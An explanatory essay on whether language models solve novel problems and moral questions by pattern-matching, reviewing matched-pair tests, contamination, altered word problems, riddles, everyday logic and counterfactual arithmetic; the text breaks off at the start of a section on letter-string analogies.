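# Pattern-matching in language models: tests of novel problem-solving and moral judgement

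## What pattern-matching means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that writes text by predicting what comes next. Such models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write software, solve competition mathematics and answer moral questions. Critics have long objected that they do this by pattern-matching, meaning that a model produces an answer because the question resembles examples in its training data, without working out how the question is put together. If the critics are right, the models should fail on problems that resemble nothing in that data, and on moral questions where the usual verdict doesn't suit the facts. Defenders reply that enough training yields general methods, or that people match patterns too.

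### How the models are trained

Training starts by giving the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... The network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the network's weights to make the real next word slightly more probable, and the process repeats over web pages, books and video transcripts. The range and frequency of these examples make up the model's training distribution. To write, the model picks a next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

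The result is fluent but not yet a good assistant. Human workers compare several responses to the same prompt and choose the best, and developers use those choices for further training. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards outputs that earn a reward, and reasoning models get more of it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) write that developers usually tune these models on worked examples, then reward them for correct answers in formal fields, such as mathematics, where a program can check them. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it can write more steps.

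An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools or in an environment. It might run code, read the error message and try again. The software around it, called the harness, controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what actions it can take. Current systems also split large tasks into subtasks and pass some to sub-agents, as a University of Michigan philosopher explains in the Mindscape podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026).

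The later stages of training complicate the critics' case. Next-word training favours anything that makes the right word more likely, including memory of a phrase. A reward for correct answers favours methods that work across many problems, although a shortcut that happens to produce the right answer receives the same reward.

### What the charge can mean

"It only matches patterns" can be any of three claims, which predict different failures. Take a standard school problem in which one pipe fills a tank in 6 hours, another fills it in 3, and the student must find how long they take together. The two pipes fill 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 of the tank each hour, so they take 2 hours.

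A critic may mean that the model recalls the answer. This is retrieval, the strongest form of pattern-matching, in which the words "2 hours" followed this question somewhere in the training data. If the times were changed to 7 and 4 hours, the model should fail, unless the training data included that version too. A model that relies on retrieval should also do worse on questions published after its training data ends. Mitchell cites GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which did very well on programming questions from before 2021, when its training data stopped, and much worse on later ones. More recent AI systems have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, and stored answers alone can't account for that.

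Or the critic may mean that the model relies on heuristics, shortcuts that work on common cases and fail on others. One such shortcut is to add the rates whenever a problem contains two rates and the word *together*. It works with any numbers, but fails when the cue appears in a problem with a different structure. The wrong answer can then be predicted by applying the shortcut. Mitchell's favourite examples come from outside arithmetic. A 2018 image classifier for skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, since rulers often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams and could still do so, using something in the wording of the questions, when researchers took the diagrams away.

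The mildest claim is that the model has real methods and can combine them in sequence, but cannot form a method that its training data lacks. On this view, the model easily solves familiar problems that are disguised or have new numbers, and fails only when no sequence of known methods would work.

"Novel" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a problem's answer is absent from the training data or that the method for solving it is, and these are very different requirements. A problem can have new numbers, such as 7 and 4 in place of 6 and 3, or new rules, such as adding in base nine or finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. It may also require combining two familiar methods that nobody has combined before, or a method that nobody has yet devised.

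| What is new | If the model recalls answers | If it relies on heuristics | If it recombines learned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Fails | Mostly passes | Passes |
| Rules | Fails | Fails where the familiar cue misleads | Passes if known steps can carry out the rule |
| Combination of methods | Fails | Mostly fails | Passes |
| Method | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Passing a test with new numbers therefore rules out pure retrieval but little else. Only the bottom row distinguishes a model that can invent methods from one that recombines known ones, and outsiders are least able to check that row because they don't know what the companies trained the model on. Mitchell told Quanta that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer, which means applying a skill from one domain in another, "when something's been trained on everything". There is also no sharp boundary between a new combination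 and a new method. Mathematicians prize proofs that bring an idea from one branch into another, and Mitchell calls it creative to join two unexpected things and have the result work.

### The sceptics and the replies

Mitchell works at the Santa Fe Institute and has studied analogy in people and machines for about four decades. Her current view is more guarded than the slogan about patterns. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said that coping with novelty takes a world model (an internal representation of how a situation works, usable for prediction and planning), or a collection of them, with analogy as a large part of it. "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity", she said. She cites their uneven results. Systems that beat people at advanced mathematics sometimes fail at elementary problems, or answer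 a question in one wording and have trouble with an equivalent one. She also told Quanta that she never would have dreamed that training on human text and images could get this far.

So she isn't claiming that the models merely look things up. Much of her complaint is that developers report accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and readers infer a general ability that the score alone can't establish.

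The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a more specific charge, that models rely on "approximate retrieval". Mitchell takes up his term in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. A model can interpolate an answer from similar questions and answers without having seen the exact question, and still lack the general capability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Approximate retrieval falls somewhere between recall and heuristics, and it is harder to refute than either because "similar" can be interpreted broadly. Test designers therefore have to define in advance what counts as similar.

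Some defenders answer that training produces general procedures. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network can't become good at predicting text without learning a model of the world that the text describes, but in autumn 2025 he also said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A system that relies on a giant table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't do a sum that isn't in the table, while a system that uses a general algorithm is competent. Networks can learn such algorithms. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues from 2022, in which a small network trained on clock arithmetic formed a general method for it.

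They add that the algorithm needn't be the one humans use, and they call the assumption that an unhumanlike method can't be a real one "mechanistic chauvinism". They and Mitchell seem to differ here, at least in emphasis. Mitchell worries that methods unlike ours will fail where nobody expects it, while they care whether a method is robust and general, even if it looks nothing like ours. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement by altering the problem and checking whether the method still works.

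The other reply is that people match patterns as well. Sripada argues that prediction shapes both human thought and language models, and that this leads to similar ways of thinking. In his Mindscape interview, he gives the example of memory for word lists, where people and models both favour the first and last items. Shared quirks like this don't show that either can invent a method. But if people also make mistakes when a familiar problem changes, researchers can learn little from a model's mistakes alone, and a fair test has to give people the same items.

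### Two ways to alter a problem

Most of the useful tests use matched pairs. The two items in each pair differ in only one respect, so a researcher can attribute a gap in score to that difference. There are two basic designs.

One test keeps the structure of a problem and changes its surface details. For example, the pipes become clerks, one of whom clears a batch of forms in 6 days and the other in 3. Together they take 2 days, the same number as in the pipe problem, so a model that has learned the method should do almost equally well on both versions. If it fails on the clerks, its success on the pipe problem depended on that problem's surface details.

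The other design keeps the surface of the problem and changes its structure. One pipe *empties* the tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3. Only one word has changed, but the tank now gains a third and loses a sixth each hour, so it takes 6 hours to fill. An advantage of this design is that researchers can count two kinds of error separately. A model that answers "2 hours" has given the answer to the familiar problem, whereas one that answers "5 hours" has probably just miscalculated.

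The method also has weaknesses. A reader may take the odd word for a typing error and answer the question the writer seems to have meant, which is scored as wrong on a test even though it would be sensible in a chat. Problems about tanks with an open drain are also common in textbooks, so a model could pass by matching that pattern instead. The altered item must therefore be unfamiliar too.

Altered problems are often simply harder, for anyone. The remedy is to subtract what happens to people:

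D = (F_model − A_model) − (F_people − A_people)

F is the score on familiar items and A is the score on altered ones. Suppose a model solves 95% of forty familiar tank problems and 70% of the altered versions, a drop of 25 points. People solve 88% and 80%, a drop of 8. D is the difference between these drops, 17 points, which is the part of the model's drop that isn't explained by the altered problems being harder for people. If people's scores had also dropped by 25 points, D would be zero, and the test would give no evidence that the model relies on familiarity more than people do.

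With only forty pairs, the model's fall has a standard error of about 8 points (treating the items as independent), so a D of 17 is only suggestive. Four hundred pairs would reduce the error to about 2.5 points. Scores near 100% cause a different problem, because they don't show whether the solver could have managed much harder familiar items.

D can also mislead when a model has memorised the familiar problems. If a second model scores 99% on those and 80% on the altered ones, its D is 11 points. It does exactly as well as people on the altered problems, so the 11 points come entirely from its inflated score on the familiar ones. Reports of D therefore have to include the score on the altered problems.

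### Moral verdicts

Much the same dispute arises over moral judgement. Training data contain many advice columns, sermons, court reports and arguments about trolley problems. A model that condemns a lie to a grieving friend may have weighed the considerations that make the lie wrong, or it may have reproduced the verdict that usually follows such a story, and its answer reads the same either way. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

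Moral questions are harder to test with than the tank problem because they often have no agreed answer to mark against. Anyone can check that the tank fills in 2 hours, but thoughtful people disagree about whether a doctor may break a confidence to protect a third party. Developers also can't train models on such questions as they do on sums, with a program that checks the result. They rely instead on the preferences of human raters, who may well prefer the verdict that sounds familiar. A researcher can measure how often a model agrees with a majority of people, but a model that copies common opinion will score very well on that measure.

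Matched pairs of cases reduce the need to agree on the right verdict, because they test how verdicts change. Suppose a nurse tells a patient's sister the diagnosis. Renaming the nurse or moving the hospital to another town should not change the verdict. But if the patient had asked for her sister to be told, a solver who condemned the disclosure should reconsider. Someone still has to make a moral judgement about which facts are relevant, though people agree about that more often than they agree about hard cases.

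Models did poorly in early tests that made small changes of this kind. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models contradicted their own ethical judgements when the question was slightly reworded or asked in another language. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are more useful for designing tests than for judging models in use now. Inconsistency is also easier to establish than its cause. A model whose verdict changes with the wording has not tracked the moral facts in that case, but consistent verdicts don't prove that a model is tracking them, since they may only reflect a consistent habit.

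### When a score misleads

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular test, from competence, the underlying capacity that the test is meant to reveal. A system can pass a test without having the capacity, or fail despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

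Language models can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. In a 2024 study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether small language models could distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when judged by the probability they assigned to each sentence. They could distinguish the sentences, but having to answer a question about grammar interfered. Similarly, a reasoning model may fail a problem when allowed few chain-of-thought steps but solve it when allowed more. Any result therefore needs to be reported with the model's name and reasoning setting.

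Unequal test conditions can distort the comparison between models and people, and therefore the measure D. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models. Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

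Successes can also be misleading, most often because the training data contains the test items or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it means the test measures memory. Mitchell notes in her Yale Review essay that exams written for people are especially vulnerable because the examiners assumed that no candidate had memorised large portions of the internet.

Even on a clean test, a model can get the right answer without finding the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. With the grids written out as numbers, OpenAI's o3 (medium reasoning effort, with programming tools) got about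 76% right, against 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, where the idea was to pick the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the right grid but said the rule was to take the colours that occur least often, put their code numbers in ascending order and pick the second.

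When the models worked from pictures, accuracy could instead understate what they had grasped. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. The human figures are incomplete, because about a fifth of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and Beger and colleagues didn't test later models. Millière and Rathkopf's point that a rule can be unintended without being false applies here too. Claude's rule about the code numbers of the rarest colours could be a heuristic or an odd but correct rule, depending on whether it still gives the right answer on other grids, such as one where the middle colour is the most common.

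That next grid must not have been in the model's training data. Researchers can write new items or keep a set private. Either works for a while, but published items can end up in the training data of later models.

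## School problems and riddles with one detail changed

Templates offer another way to avoid contamination, because they turn one published problem into many new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made templates from 100 test problems in GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and added conditions so that, for example, a division still gives a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, which produced 5,000 problems with the same solution steps as the originals.

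### Changed names, numbers and clauses

One of the problems is about the price of a phone call. Each minute costs $0.60, the price drops to $0.50 after the first 10 minutes, and the solver has to work out the cost of a 60-minute call. Besides changing names and numbers, Mirzadeh and colleagues removed or added clauses, which does change the steps:

| Version | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
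| Without the price drop | 60 × 0.60 | $36 |
| Standard | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |
| With a second drop, to $0.30 after 25 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 | $24 |
| With the second drop and 25% off bills over $10 | 24 × 0.75 | $18 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the problems to 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. For 21 of them, the score on the 100 original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new ones. The gap was negligible for GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama3-8B, but larger for several other small models. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had got into the training data, and that the models were copying solution steps from it.

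Scores also varied between sets of 100 new problems. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since the steps needed to solve the problems are the same in every set. But chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model solves 80% of such problems whatever numbers they contain, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets could easily be 15 points apart. The extra clauses lowered scores further, but longer problems are harder for people too, and there are no human scores to compare with the models'.

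The gap between old and new problems also shrank when researchers re-examined it. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models, all open-weight (anyone can download them). Their analysis gives each template its own difficulty level, because 50 versions of one problem aren't 50 independent tests. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

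Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. When Długosz's team adjusted for this, half of the remaining effects were no longer statistically significant. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared whenever they changed the style of the worked examples in the prompt. In two of the four alternative styles, the model writes a short program and a computer does the arithmetic.

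This doesn't completely rule out pattern-matching. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. And a model may do worse with larger numbers because they are rarer in its training data. That would also be a dependence on familiarity, though in arithmetic rather than in working out what the problem requires. But the result for 21 of 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to contain easier numbers, every model would have looked better on them.

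### The irrelevant sentence

The best-known result from the Apple study comes from another change, adding an irrelevant detail to a problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

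A model relying on a heuristic would make this kind of error. In most school problems every number matters, and a phrase like "but five of them" usually introduces a subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the word *discount*, which models tended to turn into a multiplication whatever the context. Adding one irrelevant sentence to each problem lowered the scores of every model they tested. Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and o1-preview also lost a good deal. Scores generally didn't recover when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers and without the irrelevant sentence, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

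The objection is that a sensible reader might also use the extra sentence, since someone who mentions the small kiwis presumably has a reason. Perhaps Oliver throws them away. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its altered problems, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new irrelevant sentences, 945 of which were usable. With all 945 included, scores fell about as much as in 2024. The experimenters then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to remove every sentence that might reasonably affect the answer. On the remaining 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

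Some of the removed sentences were unclear. In one, a later review had found that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points, not three, which could well change his total. Others look harmless, such as a remark that the bags in one problem had held 8 kilograms each "last season". GPT-5.5 removed that remark but kept one, in a problem about a later total, that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February. A careful reader would probably ignore both.

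So the filter may have removed the sentences most likely to mislead language models along with the ambiguous ones, leaving an easier test. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept about 36% of the sentences, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two often disagreed, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human ratings would be a better way to decide which sentences are fair. The set of 117 problems is also too small to rule out a loss of a few points, and the post doesn't specify whether the Claude models had their reasoning mode on.

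Even so, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* makes it hard to use the 2024 figures as evidence against current models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to ignore numbers that are plainly irrelevant. Whether the older models did too is still an open question, because nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original sentences were as debatable as the one about the kiwis.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

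A shorter problem with small numbers avoids both complaints. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used one they named after *Alice in Wonderland*. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, and the number of brothers doesn't matter.

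The original problem comes in four versions:

| Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

The June 2023 GPT-4 model answered each of the four versions of the problem 60 times for each style of prompt. It was almost always right about the family with four brothers and one sister, but almost never about the family with four sisters and one brother. Telling it to think carefully and check its work didn't remove the difference. Most other models of the time did badly on all four versions. GPT-4o had the best average, 59%, and many models never gave a correct answer.

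Nezhurina and colleagues describe the versions as differing only in their numbers, but the order also changes, with two versions mentioning the sisters first. A model that added one to the last number in the sentence would get the first and fourth rows of the table right and the other two wrong. It would still be relying on a poor heuristic, but it would fail because of the word order, not the numbers.

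Order can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also varies between versions of the problem that keep the order the same. In one version, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus varied widely as the numbers changed. In a harder problem about circles of colleagues, where only one number changes, o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time when that number was 6 and more than 80% of the time when it was 1.

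Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the opening about Alice's brothers and sisters but asked easier questions, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has or how many siblings Alice has. They also asked how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question, M + 1. Models that had failed the original did well on all of these, and most of the swings disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, recognise that Alice is a girl and add one. None of the easier questions requires seeing the family from the brother's side and counting Alice among his sisters, and this is probably the step where the models fail. Success on the easier questions doesn't show that the full problem is as easy as its parts.

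Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly every version, including one with Bob in Alice's place. Its score fell sharply on a version with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers hadn't yet published. To test whether exposure to the problem could produce this pattern, they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the one with both Alice and Bob. Training on the published problem could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment can't show that it did. The experiment also shows that a high score on versions with new numbers proves little when the training data included the template.

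Reasoning models did better, with exceptions. For them Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the siblings with male and female friends, to make leaked answers less likely:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

The model in the last row is a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Its near-zero score looks more like the result of one consistent mistake, such as leaving Alice out, than a fluctuation. On average across the friends problem and two harder ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest models without reasoning training, scored below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied much less.

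Those last two date from September 2024 and January 2025, so the results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still get the Alice problem wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues also treat it as obvious that adults would easily solve every version. They are probably right, but people can forget to count Alice too, and testing them would show how often. The study does show that a model can score above 90% on competition mathematics and still be unreliable on a problem about a family.

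### Riddles without the trick

The tests so far change the surface of a problem, or add to it, but keep the method of solution the same. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) instead took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick was no longer needed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered copy he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Another riddle describes something that lives when fed and dies when given water, and the answer is fire. In the altered copy it thrives when given water, so it must be a plant or some other living thing.

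Fascendini and colleagues gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each. They put each item in a separate conversation and asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the 5,400 responses and classified each as literal or as inventive, meaning that the response relied on a trick or an unusual reading. A human coder independently marked 240 of them and agreed closely with Claude. The human participants, 100 adults from Princeton University's volunteer pool, each answered three riddles and three altered copies on paper, in random order and with no time limit.

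Fascendini and colleagues accepted any alternative answer that logically works, such as a cowboy who rides a horse named Sunday out of town on a Monday. Their original plan had been to accept a single answer per item. The stricter marking lowers people's scores, to 36.7% on riddles and 77.4% on the copies, but the pattern is the same. With the more generous marking, the results were:

| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered copies | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
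|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
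| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The difference of differences, D, is very large:

D = (84.9 − 50.7) − (50.5 − 80.5) = 34.2 + 30.0 = 64.2 points

But more than half of it comes from the genuine riddles, where the models lead people by 34.4 points. Fascendini and colleagues excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, while the models had probably read many of the riddles in training, so that lead is weak evidence about reasoning. The models' 29.8-point deficit on the altered copies is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat people on both kinds of item and still has a D of 40 points, so D needs to be checked against the scores on each kind.

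The wrong answers suggest that models use a heuristic of looking for a trick, which they did in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered copies. People tended to err in the other direction, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to genuine riddles.

#### Testing for memory

To test how much the models had memorized, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each genuine riddle, asked them to continue it word for word, and measured how closely each continuation matched the original. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were others that none of them could complete.

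When models recalled a riddle better, they answered it correctly more often but answered its altered copy correctly less often. If better recall only reflected a stronger model or an easier topic, scores on both versions should rise with it. Instead, the stored answer helps with the original riddle and interferes with the altered one.

The effect is modest, however. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on genuine riddles and by 0.76 on altered copies. The latter would lower a model's chance of solving an altered copy from 50% to about 43%. Qwen3.5 recalled almost nothing word for word and still did 23 points worse on the copies. A general tendency to look for tricks in anything that sounds like a riddle probably accounts for much of the gap, though a model may also remember an answer without the exact wording.

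#### What the riddles leave open

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model answered with its reasoning mode on. They turned it off for Qwen3.5 because the responses took too long, and left the other models on their default settings. They also asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the study mostly measured the models' first answers, while people could take as long as they liked. A model that writes out its steps might notice that the cowboy left on Monday, so the obvious next test would be a rerun with reasoning on.

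Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also make it hard to draw a general conclusion. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the altered copies, compared with 34.6% for Claude. Evidently, a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat the old answer. The study can't explain the difference. Google may have trained the model on similar items, or its default settings may allow some reasoning that the other models lacked.

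People don't normally ask how it is possible that a cowboy arrived on Sunday, stayed one night and left on Monday, so it is reasonable for a reader to take the question as a puzzle and look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we call this pattern-matching or rational inference from surface features, because the models still don't check whether the content calls for a trick.

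That reply works better for some items than for others. "Fire" is simply wrong for something that thrives on water, even if the question sounds like a riddle. A far-fetched explanation for the cowboy item is unnecessary but may still fit the facts, and the generous marking accepts some of these. People also had an advantage because each person saw riddles and plain questions mixed together and could work out that not everything had a trick, whereas each prompt given to the models contained only one item. Putting the same mixture of six items in one prompt would make the comparison fairer.

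### Textbook logic in everyday conversation

More reasoning may not always help a model choose the right approach. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight reasoning models with three models that lack reasoning training. They asked each model whether the conclusion follows from the premise in 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. In some patterns, formal logic and ordinary judgement agree. For example, if rain makes the ground wet and it is raining, then the ground is wet. The reasoning models were nearly perfect on arguments like this.

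In six of the patterns, textbook logic and everyday reasoning give different answers. In textbook logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside, because an *if* statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Hardly anyone would argue that way in conversation. People also draw conclusions that standard logic doesn't support. Someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" will conclude that they may have cake, although the statement could be true if only fruit were allowed.

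The reasoning models mostly gave the textbook answer. They accepted almost every argument of the blue-car type, so their agreement with everyday judgement was close to 0%. Models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement when Ozeki and colleagues asked them to write out their steps, although they too scored below 50% on this pattern. Two of the comparisons involve models built from the same base model, so the later training is a likely cause of the difference.

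The instruction matters because asking whether a conclusion "follows" sounds like a logic exam, where the textbook answer is correct. So Ozeki and colleagues also told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense. All of them moved towards everyday judgement, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at medium reasoning effort, still agreed with the formal verdict about as often as with the everyday one. Instructions to follow formal logic worked much better.

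The everyday verdicts came from annotators with expertise in logic, and ordinary speakers might disagree with some of them, especially as people's judgements of an argument depend partly on its content. The models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, these errors differ from those on the riddles. In one response, a Qwen reasoning model considered whether the fact that the Eiffel Tower isn't in London implies that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. The model translated the argument into symbols, applied the rule for *if* correctly and answered yes, using a general method where most people wouldn't.

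## Analogies and sums under unfamiliar rules

Unlike the tests so far, counterfactual tasks keep the task but change an ordinary rule of arithmetic or language that usually goes unstated. For example, a model might have to add in base nine instead of base ten, or continue an alphabetical pattern in a shuffled alphabet. A model that relies on familiar answers or steps should do much worse under the new rule.

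A low score could also mean that the model misread the instructions. The design therefore includes a comprehension check, a much easier question that tests only whether the model understood the new rule.

### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks of this kind, and the simplest is adding two-digit numbers. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine and the second column counts nines instead of tens:

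- In the units column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1.
- In the nines column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again.
- The answer is 100.

Converting to base ten confirms this. The two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, which add up to 81, or 9 × 9. A model that ignores the new rule will answer 89, which can't be right because base nine has no digit 9. For the comprehension check, the model has to name the number that follows a given one, such as 30 after 28.

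Some of the other tasks were:

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming in Python | The first item in a list is number 0 | The first item is number 1 | Pick an item from a short list |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swap places | Say where these pieces start |
| Placing fingers for guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string |
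| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Rotated or upside down | Add a line at the top |

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM 2, with and without a request to think step by step. The models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual ones. GPT-4 generally passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstood instructions can't explain most of its drop in accuracy. The other models failed the checks more often, so their results are harder to interpret, even where accuracy in addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

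All the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen many more examples of them. GPT-4 also did best with the one altered guitar tuning that is popular among guitarists. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between addition in base ten and in the other bases, but the gap remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16.

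However, models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the altered version too, which suggests that part of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

The researchers didn't test people, so we can't calculate D, the difference between the models' drop and people's. The researchers expect people would manage the altered tasks with enough time. That is plausible, but anyone who has added in base ten since childhood will make some mistakes in base nine. The models tested date from 2023 and had no reasoning training. Current reasoning models write out calculations far longer than a two-digit sum, so the old scores are a poor guide to how they would perform.

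### A shuffled alphabet

Studies in a long-running dispute about analogies use the same design, this time with human participants. The dispute concerns letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple setting for studying analogy. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

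In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle and did well on several other kinds of analogy. The researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without specific training for it.

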